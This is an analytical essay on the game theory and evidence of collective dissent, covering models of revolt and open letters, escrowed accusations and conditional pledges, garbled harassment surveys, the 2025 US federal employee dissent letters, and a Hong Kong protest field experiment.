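The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a revolt. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* sets out the version common in models of revolution. Anyone who joins a successful revolt receives a reward, b. Joining has a cost, c, which differs from person to person. The regime falls if more than a share q of the population joins. People know their own costs but not the average cost.

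Suppose everyone with a cost below some cutoff joins, and consider a person exactly at the cutoff. The share of others who join is the share with lower costs. This person has no idea where they rank, so every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance that more than q join is therefore 1 − q, and the expected reward is b(1 − q). At the cutoff, the expected reward must equal the cost:

c* = b(1 − q).

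If the reward is 100 and the regime falls when more than 60% of people join, people join if their cost is below 40. If the threshold is 80%, they join only if their cost is below 20. Someone certain of success would join at any cost below 100.

The regime falls if enough people have costs below the cutoff. Suppose individual costs follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 5. For the regime to fall, the average cost has to be below about 38.7 when 60% of people are needed, and below about 15.8 when 80% are needed. Raising q therefore protects the regime both by making fewer people willing to join and by increasing the number who must join for it to fall.

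In this model, each participant bears the same burden whether the crowd is ten or ten thousand, so punishment is not diluted. Other participants matter only because they make success more likely. But the method requires only that people become more willing to act as others join, so it also applies to the letter.

### The letter when its value is uncertain

Suppose signing is worth the same to all hundred colleagues, but each has only a private estimate of how much. A colleague whose estimate is below 5 won't sign, because the expected penalty is 5 even if everyone signs. Someone with an estimate of 6 has to allow for some colleagues having estimates below 5 and not signing. If the typical error is 1, this person should expect a penalty of about 8 even if everyone with an estimate above 5 signs, so they won't sign either. People whose estimates are above 50 will sign whatever others do, which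 leads people with slightly lower estimates to sign too.

The two chains meet at the value that just compensates the colleague on the margin. Everyone with a higher estimate signs, and the marginal colleague doesn't know how many people that is. Every number of other signers from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the list, including this colleague, is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 100. As before, the expected penalty is 50 on a list of up to ten people and 500/n on a longer list of n. The average is

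(1/100) × (10 × 50 + 500/11 + 500/12 + … + 500/100) ≈ 5 + 11.3 = 16.3.

The colleague expects about fifty signatures on average, and a list of exactly fifty would carry an expected penalty of 10. The average penalty across the possible list lengths is higher because very short lists raise the penalty more than long ones lower it. Being one of five signers instead of fifty adds 40 to the expected penalty, while being one of ninety-five reduces it by less than 5.

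In the original example, signing is worth 10 and nobody signs, although each person would gain 5 on average if everyone did. If signing were worth 20, everyone would sign, even though a lone signer would still lose 30 on balance. Participation can therefore begin even when nobody is actually willing to act alone, as long as the chain of reasoning leads to a hypothetical person who would be.

In a group of this size, full participation can last if signing is worth more than 5. When people are uncertain, it is the outcome to expect if signing is worth more than 16.3. Above 50, everyone staying silent is no longer a possible outcome. The first two thresholds depend on how many people the employer can punish.

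| Punishment capacity, B | Full list can last above | Uncertainty selects a full list above | Silence is impossible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 9.8 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 16.3 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 25.9 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 42.2 | 50 |

When colleagues have only private estimates of the payoffs, reducing the number of them the employer can punish from ten to one changes the expected outcome from nobody signing to everybody signing, although silence would still be an equilibrium if they knew the payoffs exactly. If colleagues value signing at 10, the employer needs to be able to punish only six of them for silence to be the expected outcome, far fewer than it would need to rule out everybody signing.

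In large groups, the middle value is close to

C × s × (1 − ln s),

where s is the share of the group that the authority can punish and ln is the natural logarithm. If the staff grew to a thousand and the employer could still punish only ten, s would be 1% and the value would fall to about 2.8. Colleagues who value signing at 10 would then all sign. That would be a large benefit from numbers alone, but it depends on people in a staff of a thousand thinking that three signatures are as likely as five hundred. Anyone who had watched previous letters fail would probably be more pessimistic.

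The colleagues might also avoid the bad outcome by talking first. Morris and Shin describe a version of the two-person game in which the players announce their estimates before choosing. If a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's participation, both can safely be honest, and they can act together whenever it would benefit them. But if each wants the other to act whether or not they act themselves, both have a reason to exaggerate, and they can no longer rely on honest announcements to reach the best outcome. Colleagues have the same reason to exaggerate when they would all enjoy a better policy whether or not they had signed for it.

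### What public information changes

These results depend on people having little information in common. Suppose a newspaper publishes an estimate of what the protest is worth, and both would-be protesters read it. Each can then infer something about what the other believes. If the estimate is accurate enough, either outcome can again be self-fulfilling.

Morris and Shin calculate how accurate it has to be. If σ is the typical error of the private estimates and τ that of the public one, both as fractions of the penalty for acting alone, there is a single equilibrium whatever the published figure if

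(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

In the protest example, where the penalty is 100, private errors of 10 leave a single equilibrium as long as the public error is at least about 17. When private errors are only 1, a public estimate with an error of 5 can bring back several equilibria. So even when people's own sources are much more accurate than the newspaper, it may again be impossible to predict from theory what they will do.

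Public information has a large effect even when only one equilibrium remains. Suppose the private error is 10, the public error is 20 and the newspaper's figure is 33. Each person combines their private information with the newspaper's figure into an overall estimate, and will protest only if it is above about 82, instead of the usual 50. Someone whose private information is encouraging has to assume that the other person is probably less optimistic. If the newspaper's figure were 67, an estimate of 18 would be enough. Morris and Shin suggest that financial markets may react strongly to central bank announcements for this reason, even when they contain little news.

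People can also base their expectations on earlier participation. If ninety-five colleagues signed last month and everyone saw the list, nobody has reason to think this month's total is equally likely to be 0 or 99. When signing is worth 10, people can therefore keep signing even though they would not have started with only private estimates. When signing is worth 20, the calculation selects full participation, but years of empty lists may have convinced everyone that nobody else will sign.

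A history of failed revolts can also bring back several equilibria. Global games usually allow only one attempt, but in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, people can attack repeatedly and learn more over time. When a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest. Private information that arrives later may make another attack possible but not inevitable. The regime's underlying strength may then predict whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts. Quiet periods and crises can alternate even though nothing about the regime has changed.

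Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the theory to any number of players and actions. They found that tiny errors still leave only one outcome, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed. The distribution does not affect the outcome for the hundred identical colleagues, because they have the same payoffs and only two choices, but it might in a group with one especially powerful or well-informed member.

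### Vanguards, propaganda and loyalists

If beliefs about other people determine whether a revolt begins, activists have a reason to change those beliefs. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) models a revolutionary vanguard, such as a guerrilla group, that uses violence to show how many people oppose the government. Because the group depends on the population for hiding places, recruits and information, it can carry out more attacks where discontent is widespread. Citizens see the attacks and then decide whether to revolt.

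In the model, the level of violence is the sum of the vanguard's effort, the public's discontent and luck. Suppose citizens expect an effort of 20 and discontent of 50, and so violence of 70, but observe 90. If they are equally unsure about discontent and luck, they attribute half of the extra 20 to each and raise their estimate of discontent to 60. If they observe violence of 50 instead, they lower it to 40. Citizens can work out how hard the vanguard is likely to be trying, so on average its effort doesn't mislead them. But the vanguard can't reduce its effort, because citizens would take the drop in violence as a sign that it had less support.

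Unlike the lifelong dissidents in Lohmann's account, whose protests reveal nothing, Bueno de Mesquita's extremists can convey information because they need other people's help to fight.

This model has more than one equilibrium even when citizens have private information. Even the angriest citizen won't revolt without expecting enough others to join, so nothing starts the chain of reasoning that would draw people in. A society can therefore be in an equilibrium where nobody ever revolts, however discontented people are, or in one where a revolt occurs if discontent is high enough. Poverty or a weak army affects turnout only in the second equilibrium. This may be one reason the conditions that scholars consider causes of revolution are much more common than revolutions.

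The effect of vanguards is hard to measure. The National Liberation Front's terrorist campaign helped start the Algerian War of Independence, and violence by Argentine guerrilla groups around 1970 preceded a much larger insurgency. But a vanguard has little reason to fight where nobody will follow. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, vanguards are more active in societies that are already prepared to revolt, and those societies would be more likely to see a change of regime even without a vanguard. A correlation between early violence and later uprisings is therefore weak evidence that the violence caused the uprisings.

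Governments try to influence the same beliefs. In a 2013 model by the economist Chris Edmond, a regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look harder to overthrow than it is. Citizens know the regime has this incentive and discount what they see, but they may still not be able to tell a bluff from real strength.

A regime also depends on loyalists, who face a coordination problem of their own, as Karklins and Petersen argued about 1989. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith 2018) models loyalists and opponents in one global game. Opponents want to rebel only if the regime is going to fall, and loyalists want to defend it only if it is going to survive. The regime survives if its basic strength plus the loyalists' support exceeds the share of opponents who rebel. Suppose its basic strength alone can withstand a rebellion by anything less than 20% of opponents,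 and there are half as many loyalists as opponents. If 60% of the loyalists defend the regime, it falls only once half of its opponents rebel. If only 20% do, it falls once 30% of its opponents rebel.

Opponents and officials watch each other. Harsher repression discourages opponents, which makes it safer for officials to remain loyal. Buying officials' loyalty also discourages opponents, so a regime can use one method in place of the other. Public news has an even larger effect than it would if there were only one group, and both groups respond to it equally, even if officials have much better private information. An officer may know that the government's finances are sound, but if the public believes the government is bankrupt, the officer has to prepare for a large rebellion. Tyson and Smith conclude that a regime can't secure its supporters' loyalty by reassuring only them.

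### Whether people behave this way

Real people are unlikely to follow a long chain of reasoning about one another's beliefs. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, cite earlier experiments in which participants failed to reason through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the protest example, three steps of reasoning beyond the people who would always or never act bring the cutoffs only to 31 and 69. Anyone with an estimate between those numbers would still not know what to do.

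Morris and Shin reply that nobody needs to follow the whole chain of reasoning. A person can reach the same decision by estimating the payoffs, assuming that every level of participation is equally likely, and choosing whichever action is better on average. This is easy enough, but the theory's prediction then depends on whether people really are that unsure how many others will take part.

Heinemann and his co-authors tested this with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of fifteen. In each round, a student could take a safe payment or gamble on an amount Y, which the computer drew at random between 10 and 90. The gamble paid off only if enough of the group chose it, and fewer were needed when Y was higher. In most sessions, nine of the fifteen had to gamble if Y was 44, but only five if it was 60. In about half of the sessions, everyone saw Y. In the others, each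 student privately saw a number within 10 of Y.

Nearly all the students gambled when the number was high enough and took the safe payment otherwise. The table shows the average Y at which gambling began to succeed among first-time participants in those sessions.

| Safe payment | Lowest Y at which gambling together beats the safe payment | Prediction with private numbers | Observed with private numbers | Observed when everyone saw Y |
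|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The prediction was close when the safe payment was 20, but students were considerably bolder than predicted when it was 50. Changing the payoffs shifted their behavior in the direction the theory implies, but the theory would be hard to rely on for the exact cutoff.

The results also count against the claim that public information makes behavior unpredictable. In theory, groups in which everyone saw Y could have settled on very different cutoffs, but their cutoffs varied no more than those of groups with private numbers. Students were somewhat more willing to gamble when everyone saw Y. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), the published version of the study, also reports only small differences between the two conditions. When theory allows two equilibria, a group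 isn't necessarily equally likely to end up in either.

A second experiment came closer to the revolt formula. For *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2004), the same three researchers offered participants a choice between a safe payment and a gamble that paid €15 if at least K of the N people in their group chose it. Participants made all their decisions without learning what others had done. The global-game rule is to gamble if the safe payment is below

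15 × (1 − (K − 1)/N),

which is b(1 − q) for a small group. When seven of ten people have to gamble, the cutoff is €6. From the Frankfurt participants' choices, the researchers calculated how often ten of them drawn at random would succeed. The figure was 88% with a safe payment of €4.50, 22% at €6 and 4% at €7.50. Here the formula identified almost exactly where cooperation would break down.

The rule did less well elsewhere. When success required five of seven people to gamble and the safe payment was €7.50, the chance of success was 13% in Frankfurt, 83% in Barcelona and 68% in Cologne. The rule predicts failure in that game when the safe payment is above about €6.40, so it was right only in Frankfurt. The Barcelona sample was small, and the Cologne participants were at a meeting for highly intelligent people, where some already knew one another and played for lower stakes. Still, a theory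 that considers only payoffs can't explain such differences between groups. Workers with a history of acting together might sign a letter that workers elsewhere, facing the same payoffs, would not.

The rule worked better as advice. Given how others in their own city behaved, 78% of participants in Frankfurt, 65% in Barcelona and 88% in Cologne would have done better following the rule than their own judgment. People tended to be too optimistic about gambles that required the whole group and too pessimistic about those that required only a third of the other members. If the same is true of open letters, people may be too reluctant to sign those that need only a few names.

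No authority punished anybody in these experiments, and in the second one a failed gamble cost at most a forgone €15. Heinemann and his co-authors expected people to become more cautious as the stakes rose, because people are generally less willing to risk larger sums. If colleagues could lose their jobs, signing might have to be worth well over 16.3 before they all signed.

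## Reports and letters that take effect only if enough people sign, 2012 to 2026

Unlike in those experiments, somebody inside an organization usually has to go first. Lawyers, engineers and economists have tried to remove the risk of going first by hiding each person's name until enough others have signed.

### Accusations in escrow

An escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds something, usually money, until an agreed condition is met. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed using escrows for accusations. Someone who has suffered harassment leaves an allegation with an agent, who forwards it only after receiving another allegation against the same person. If a second one never arrives, neither the employer nor the accused learns of the first. Ayres and Unkovic also discussed escrows for whistleblowing and described a version for workplace dating, where telling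 a colleague of one's interest might itself be harassment. In that version, the agent tells the two people only if both are interested.

The nonprofit Callisto runs a matching system of this kind for survivors of sexual assault who have an American college email address. Callisto asks for the state where the assault happened, the survivor's contact details, and a unique identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle. A match occurs when two survivors enter the same identifier. Until then, according to Anjana Rajan of Callisto, nobody else can decrypt an entry. After a match, a lawyer whom Callisto calls an options counselor can read the entries and contacts each survivor separately.

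After a match, the survivors decide for themselves whether to take formal action, and Callisto sends nothing to the police or the college. They can therefore learn that someone else has named the same person before they accept any risk. An earlier version sent matches to the college's Title IX office, which handles complaints of sex discrimination. The New York Health Foundation describes the plan to send them to an attorney instead, as part of an expansion meant to detect people who offend at more than one institution.

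The recorded figures cover access rather than use. In *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*, Callisto reports that over half a million students on 38 campuses could use its tools by the end of the 2021–22 academic year. The number who made an entry matters a great deal, because matches quickly become rare as use falls. If a perpetrator has three victims and each has a 50% chance of making an entry, the chance that at least two do so and produce a match is 50%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of a match is only 2.8%.

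### A secret pledge among a hundred colleagues

The hundred colleagues could use a similar arrangement for their letter. A *conditional commitment* is a pledge to act that takes effect only if enough others make the same pledge. Suppose each colleague can send a signed pledge to a lawyer outside the company. If at least 51 pledges arrive by Friday, the lawyer publishes the letter with all their names. Otherwise, she destroys them. As before, signing is worth 10, and the employer can punish ten people, who lose 50 each.

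| Others who pledge | Gain from staying out | Gain from pledging |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 59 | 0 | +1.7 |
| 99 | 0 | +5 |

If 59 others also pledge, the published list has sixty names, and each signer expects to lose 8.3 and gain something worth 10. Pledging never leaves a colleague worse off on average, whatever the others do.

Yet it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse. If nobody else pledges, one pledge has no effect, so a colleague loses nothing by refusing. The same is true if up to 49 people have pledged, since one more would still leave the list short. Forty-nine people could pledge and fifty-one refuse, and nobody would have a reason to change.

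This silence is much easier to break than the silence around the open letter, because the first person to pledge loses nothing. Even a slight chance that fifty others will pledge is reason enough to pledge. In practice, pledging takes a little time and worry. If that lowers a colleague's payoff by 0.1, the colleague should pledge if there is more than a 2% chance that everyone else will. Announcing the scheme at a staff meeting, where it becomes common knowledge, might be enough to start it.

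The calculation changes if the list can leak. Suppose a colleague thinks that either all the others will pledge, with probability p, or none will. If the pledge fails, there is a chance L that the employer sees the list anyway and punishes the one person on it. That person doesn't get the satisfaction of speaking out, because the letter never appears. Pledging is then worthwhile only if

5p > 50L(1 − p).

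| Chance that a failed list leaks, L | Expected loss of a lone pledger | Confidence in the others needed to pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any above 0% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 9% |
| 2% | 1 | 17% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 33% |
| 10% | 5 | 50% |
| 50% | 25 | 83% |

The corresponding figure for an ordinary open letter is 89%. A 10% leak risk therefore undoes a good part of what secrecy achieved. It also gives people who expect others to refuse a positive reason to refuse too, which makes silence a stable equilibrium again.

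An employer could also sabotage the pledge without seeing the list. If forty loyal managers pledged alongside eleven real critics, the count would reach 51 and the lawyer would publish. The employer could then ignore the managers and punish ten of the eleven. The lawyer therefore has to know something about who is pledging as well as how many.

A single trigger of 51 suits colleagues who all value signing equally. If their values differ, each could name a minimum number of signatures, and the lawyer could publish the longest list that meets the minimum of everyone on it. In the earlier example, where values run evenly from 0 to 25, the lawyer starts with all hundred names and repeatedly removes anyone whose minimum is higher than the length of the list. This leaves 80 people, then 75, 73 and finally 72. The letter has 72 signatures, the same high equilibrium as before, but doesn't need the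 initial push that public signing would.

Conditional pledges can also reduce free riding if the trigger is high enough. Suppose 100 colleagues care only about changing the policy, and the employer will change it if the letter appears. With a trigger of 51, someone who expects seventy others to pledge would rather stay out. Raising the trigger to 100 makes every pledge essential, but it also lets a single refusal stop the letter.

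### Safety and corroboration

Callisto's threshold is two reports, which would be useless for the letter, where each signer's risk of retaliation starts to fall only with the eleventh name. A second report of sexual misconduct helps mainly by making the first more believable.

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a manager harasses subordinates. A given subordinate has a 50% chance of complaining if the manager does and a 5% chance if not. One complaint raises the investigator's estimate to 71%, and a second, independent one raises it to 96%. If the company dismisses managers only when it is at least 90% sure, the first complainant achieves nothing alone and may face retaliation.

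In *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) model individuals who don't know whether others will report the same manager and so establish a pattern of behavior. In their model, people underreport if and only if the misconduct is widespread. Each of ten victims has to guess what the other nine will do, a problem that a manager's only victim doesn't face. Managers who mistreat the most people may therefore benefit most from underreporting.

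In the model, several policies can encourage reporting, including confidential holding tanks (a form of escrow), publicity about misconduct, sanctions that respond more strongly to reports, and well-chosen damage awards. But Cheng and Hsiaw show that such policies can also be ineffective or backfire. For instance, managers may respond by avoiding mentoring their subordinates, which affects reporting.

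A second person can dilute the risk of punishment just by being another target, but to corroborate an accusation, they need separate evidence about the same manager. A friend who repeats the first complainant's story adds almost nothing. An escrow can help with corroboration because each person makes a deposit before learning of the other's. Callisto's separate incident log, which stores a time-stamped account, could likewise show that a survivor's story predates the match.

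Corroboration can still make people safer indirectly. If two complaints get a manager dismissed, that manager can no longer punish either complainant. This protection is much weaker when the threat comes from the organization's leaders and the complaint is about their own policy.

### Complaints that a computer might have made

Another approach protects a single complainant without waiting for a second. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested it with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. The firm's senior management wanted to know how much harassment there was, according to the researchers' summary for VoxDev, a development economics website. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about threatening behavior, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors.

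The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of workers directly and used "hard garbling" for the others. In hard garbling, a computer records a random subset of workers as having complained, whatever they answered. A worker whose record shows a complaint can therefore plausibly deny having made it.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers report harassment, and the computer changes one in five of the other 940 answers to a complaint. The records then show 248 complaints. If a supervisor sees one of them, there is only a 24% chance that the worker really complained. Management can still work out how many workers reported harassment. The 752 workers without a recorded complaint are four-fifths of those who said no, so 940 said no and the other 60 reported harassment.

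| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behavior | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

The three increases are similar in absolute terms, each between four and five percentage points. The first two percentages are so large because hardly anyone reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly.

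Boudreau and colleagues tried two other ways to reassure workers. Having interviewers build rapport with them first didn't significantly increase reporting overall, though the effect may differ between men and women. Leaving workers' teams out of the records didn't significantly increase it either, and it prevented the researchers from calculating statistics for each team. Workers seem to have been less reassured by a promise that the data would be harder to trace than by a record that couldn't prove what they had said.

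Garbling hides the first real complaint among others recorded at random. In the example, a thousand workers would produce about 200 recorded complaints even if none of them complained, so the first worker to complain would not be the only one on record. Garbling can't protect the signers of an open letter this way, because readers would dismiss a list to which a computer had added names at random.

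Garbling provides this safety but makes it harder for complaints to corroborate one another. In a team of ten where nobody complains, the computer would still record two complaints on average, so two complaints are no evidence against the supervisor. Management can learn how common harassment is and, with enough data, where it is worse, but it can't discipline anyone based on one garbled answer. The experiment also measured what workers reported, which may include false complaints, since deniability makes those safer too.

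The results suggest a limit to matching systems. Boudreau and colleagues found that victims were often isolated in their teams. If a supervisor has harassed only one person, an escrow that waits for a second report will never release the first. Many workers also reported harassment once they could deny having reported it, although nobody had promised them a second witness, so doubts about corroboration can't have been the only reason they had stayed quiet.

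### Three letters from federal staff

In the summer of 2025, employees of several US federal agencies published letters criticizing the Trump administration's policies. Many signed by name and others anonymously, which makes the letters a rough test of whether numbers protect people. Michigan Public (2025) reported that 92 employees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, signed the Bethesda Declaration by name in June. By late July more than 475 had signed by name or anonymously, according to Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Rallying for Science* (2025).

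Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent" on June 30. Counts of its signers differ, partly because some include former employees. The science magazine Eos reports 620 signatories, including more than 300 identified in the letter as EPA staff, 170 of them by name. *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter* (Bogardus, 2025) reports, based on emails released under the Freedom of Information Act, that an official color-coded 215 names and found 160 current employees. The agency put 145 people on leave on July 3.

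In August, 192 current and former employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) signed Stand Up for Science's *The FEMA Katrina Declaration*, 154 of them anonymously. Only fourteen active employees gave their names, according to Associated Press' *FEMA workers who sounded alarm over nation’s disaster preparedness reinstated* (2026), and the agency put all fourteen on leave the next day. Early reports in CBS News' *FEMA suspends employees who signed letter blasting Trump-era changes to agency* put the number suspended at more than twenty.

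| Agency | Named current staff | Put on leave | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 92 | 1 | none reported |
| EPA | about 160 | about 145 | 15 to 20 |
| FEMA | 14 | 14 | 1 |

The EPA put about nine in ten of its signers on leave, compared with about one in a hundred at the NIH, even though the EPA had the most signers. If these agencies had all had the same limited capacity to punish, the EPA's signers should have been the safest. The National Science Foundation and NASA disciplined nobody for similar letters, according to *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) by PEER, a group that supports public employees and is helping six of the fired EPA workers. The attitude of each agency's leaders evidently mattered much more than the number of names. With so few cases, that difference in attitude could easily hide an effect of numbers.

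How many people the EPA could punish also depended on the punishment. It could send 145 people home with full pay almost at once, but it used heavier penalties more sparingly. It suspended about a hundred people for two weeks without pay, according to the union's figures in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). Estimates of the number fired range from around 15, in Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025), to 20, in a letter to the agency from the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) and other senators. That is between 10% and 14% of those put on leave.

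This would fit an agency that could lose only so many staff, but it would equally fit one that wanted to make an example of a few people and would have fired two from a list of fifteen. FEMA, with a much shorter list, fired one of its signers, according to Lawyers for Good Government's *FEMA Whistleblowers Reinstated* (2025). To show that numbers protected the EPA's staff, we would need to know what the same leaders would have done to the signers of a shorter list.

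The EPA also chose its targets selectively. Officials removed union representatives from the list, Bogardus reports, and the agency justified the dismissals by saying that those fired had public-facing roles. Seven of them were still on probation. Their lawyers argue, according to Danielle Kaeding of Wisconsin Public Radio, that the agency chose probationary employees because they had no right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' cases. If the lawyers are right, new employees faced a much higher risk than the average, and union officials a much lower one. An authority that punishes people in a fixed order can deter more people with the same capacity than one that chooses at random.

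Anonymous signers seem to have fared much better, but secrecy protected them. They made the letters look more widely supported without sharing the named signers' risk. About 80% of FEMA's signers were anonymous. If all hundred colleagues in the example signed but eighty withheld their names, each of the other twenty would expect to lose 25 instead of 5.

John Logan, a professor of labor studies, said in E&E News' *‘Political retaliation’* that it was almost unprecedented for so many employees to sign such a letter, and that they must have believed something would protect them. They may have counted on their numbers or on the law. According to a letter from House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026), the EPA's ethics office found that the signers were exercising their First Amendment rights, and the day before their leave began, an agency lawyer warned against punishing them. The EPA's administrator,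 Lee Zeldin, has said he acted on the advice of counsel.

FEMA's much shorter list of names came after the EPA had punished signers. That is consistent with the punishment having frightened FEMA's staff, but they may also have differed from the EPA's staff in other ways. The three letters are also a biased sample, because a letter that organizers abandoned for lack of names would have left no public record.

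The EPA case also shows why a secret list is safer than a public one that organizers hope to withdraw. Stand Up for Science, which helped organize the letter, took the names off its website within days. But EPA officials recovered them from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and one wrote that he had screenshots of every name on his phone.

Some of the punishments have since ended, though not because more people signed. FEMA reinstated its fourteen employees in early December 2025, put them back on leave after a day, and reinstated them again in April 2026 after a new secretary took over its parent department. Jenna Norton, the NIH employee who had been on leave and one of the Bethesda Declaration's lead organizers, returned to work in May 2026. Katz Banks Kumin's *One Year Later, Reinstated NIH Whistleblower Dr. Jenna Norton Is Still Waiting* (2026) reports that her whistleblower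 complaint is still pending.

Six fired EPA workers appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in late 2025, and seven others sued in July 2026. In September their union also sued, over the agency's decision to end the union's contract. Wagner (2026), in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, reports that the union accuses the agency of stripping employees of bargaining rights partly to make it easier to discipline the signers. If that is true, the EPA responded to a long list of signers by increasing its capacity to punish, which is fixed at ten in the example of the hundred colleagues.

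## Field experiments on whether people join when others do, 2016 to 2025

The letters from federal staff differed in subject, timing and readership as well as in length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of numbers. An experiment can change only how many other people someone expects to take part. If safety in numbers is the main influence on that person's decision, expecting more people to take part should make them more willing to join. In 2016 four economists tested this on a march in Hong Kong and found that expecting a larger turnout made people less willing to join.

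### A march in Hong Kong

Supporters of democracy in Hong Kong held a march every July 1, the anniversary of the city's return from Britain to China in 1997. After about half a million people marched in 2003, the government withdrew a proposed national security law. Marchers in 2016 had more modest aims. They wanted to denounce the chief executive, C. Y. Leung, whom they considered corrupt, and to build support for democratic parties before that year's legislative elections.

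A week before the march, Cantoni and colleagues emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They asked students whether they planned to march and what percentage of the study's participants they thought planned to. A guess within two percentage points earned HK$10, a little over one US dollar. About 17% of the students planned to march or were leaning toward it. The average guess was close, at 15.8%, but students who guessed too low averaged about 8%, and those who guessed too high averaged about 36%.

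The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two-thirds of the students of their guesses and told them the true figure. They then asked everyone to predict again how many participants would actually march. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

The effect appears only when students who guessed low are separated from those who guessed high, so the researchers would have missed it without the initial guesses. A student who had guessed 8% would expect a bigger march after hearing the figure of 17%, while one who had guessed 36% would expect a smaller one. The two groups' opposite reactions nearly cancelled out in the average. Overall, 3.1% of the students who heard the figure marched, compared with 2.7% of those who didn't.

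| Initial guess | Effect of hearing the figure on expected turnout | Marched without hearing it | Marched after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | −9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned to expect higher turnout from other students were less likely to march, and those who learned to expect lower turnout were more likely to. Combining the groups, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that when students expected turnout among the others to be one percentage point higher, their own chance of marching fell by about 0.55 percentage points. They warn against taking this estimate too literally, because the figure students heard also changed how many people they expected to turn out from the city as a whole.

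Only 37 students in the study marched. Even so, among those who had guessed too high, the gap between 18 marchers and one is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from those who had guessed too low is weaker, and the margin of error includes zero effect.

The researchers relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched, and used list experiments to check how candid the students were. About 22% of students openly supported violence in pursuit of political rights, while the list experiment put the true figure at about 39%. But they found no significant concealment of nonviolent views, even support for independence, so students probably had little reason to lie about a peaceful march. Students who took the turnout figure as a hint from the researchers to march, or as evidence that the cause was good, would have been more likely to march after learning that more people were going.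 The researchers found the opposite, so neither reaction explains the result.

If people always reacted this way, both halves of the argument for a tipping point would fail. In a graph like Granovetter's, the curve would slope downward and cross the 45-degree line only once. If people expected each march to be as large as the last, a march ten points larger than usual would lead to one 5.5 points smaller than usual, then one three points larger, until turnout settled back to normal. People would be most willing to march when they expected nobody else to, so the movement could start by itself, but it could not keep nearly everyone involved. Cantoni and colleagues caution, however, that the effect could weaken or even change direction at other levels of turnout.

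### What a guess reveals

Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, raise a subtler objection to the payment for accurate guesses. A student who earns money only for guessing within two points should name roughly the most likely turnout. But the decision to march should depend on the average of all the turnouts the student thinks possible, weighted by their likelihood.

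A student's best guess of turnout and the average turnout they expect can move in opposite directions. Suppose a student thinks 14% is the most likely turnout but also sees some chance of a much larger one, so that the average is 27%. Learning that the figure is 17% raises the guess and lowers the average. If the student then stays home, it may be because they now expect a smaller crowd on average, even though the higher guess makes it look as if a larger crowd put them off.

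Canen and Chakraborty simulated students' beliefs using beta distributions, a family of curves that can lean to either side, to see how often the most likely turnout and the average turnout might move in opposite directions. This happened in 34.8% of the simulated cases. They do not claim to have refuted the experiment, since the original interpretation holds if students' beliefs were roughly symmetrical.

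Their simulation weakens the weaker half of the evidence more than the stronger half. In the beta distributions they use, the average always lies between the most likely value and 50%. If a student's most likely figure was above 17%, so was their average, and both would fall when the student learned the truth. All the reversals in the simulation must therefore come from students who guessed too low.

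Canen and Chakraborty need a different shape of beliefs to reverse the result for high guessers. In a separate example, students think 30% is the most likely turnout, but their average expectation is just under 16.5% because they also give a lot of weight to a very small march. Some students may have thought like this, but it would be surprising if they accounted for most of the rise from 0.9% to 7.3%.

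### Why company might put people off

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why students might march less when they expected others to march more. One is free riding. A large march could put pressure on the government and show that the movement was still strong, but a student who expected enough others to march had less reason to spend a hot, wet afternoon on the street. Consistent with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march, even after allowing for their political views and how many others they expected to march. Altruism could also lead people to march for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

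Students also thought that a larger protest was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. As with the letter, that would make each marcher less safe only if the chance of a crackdown rose faster than the number of marchers. The survey didn't measure how likely students thought any one marcher was to get hurt, so it doesn't establish that they felt less safe in a larger crowd.

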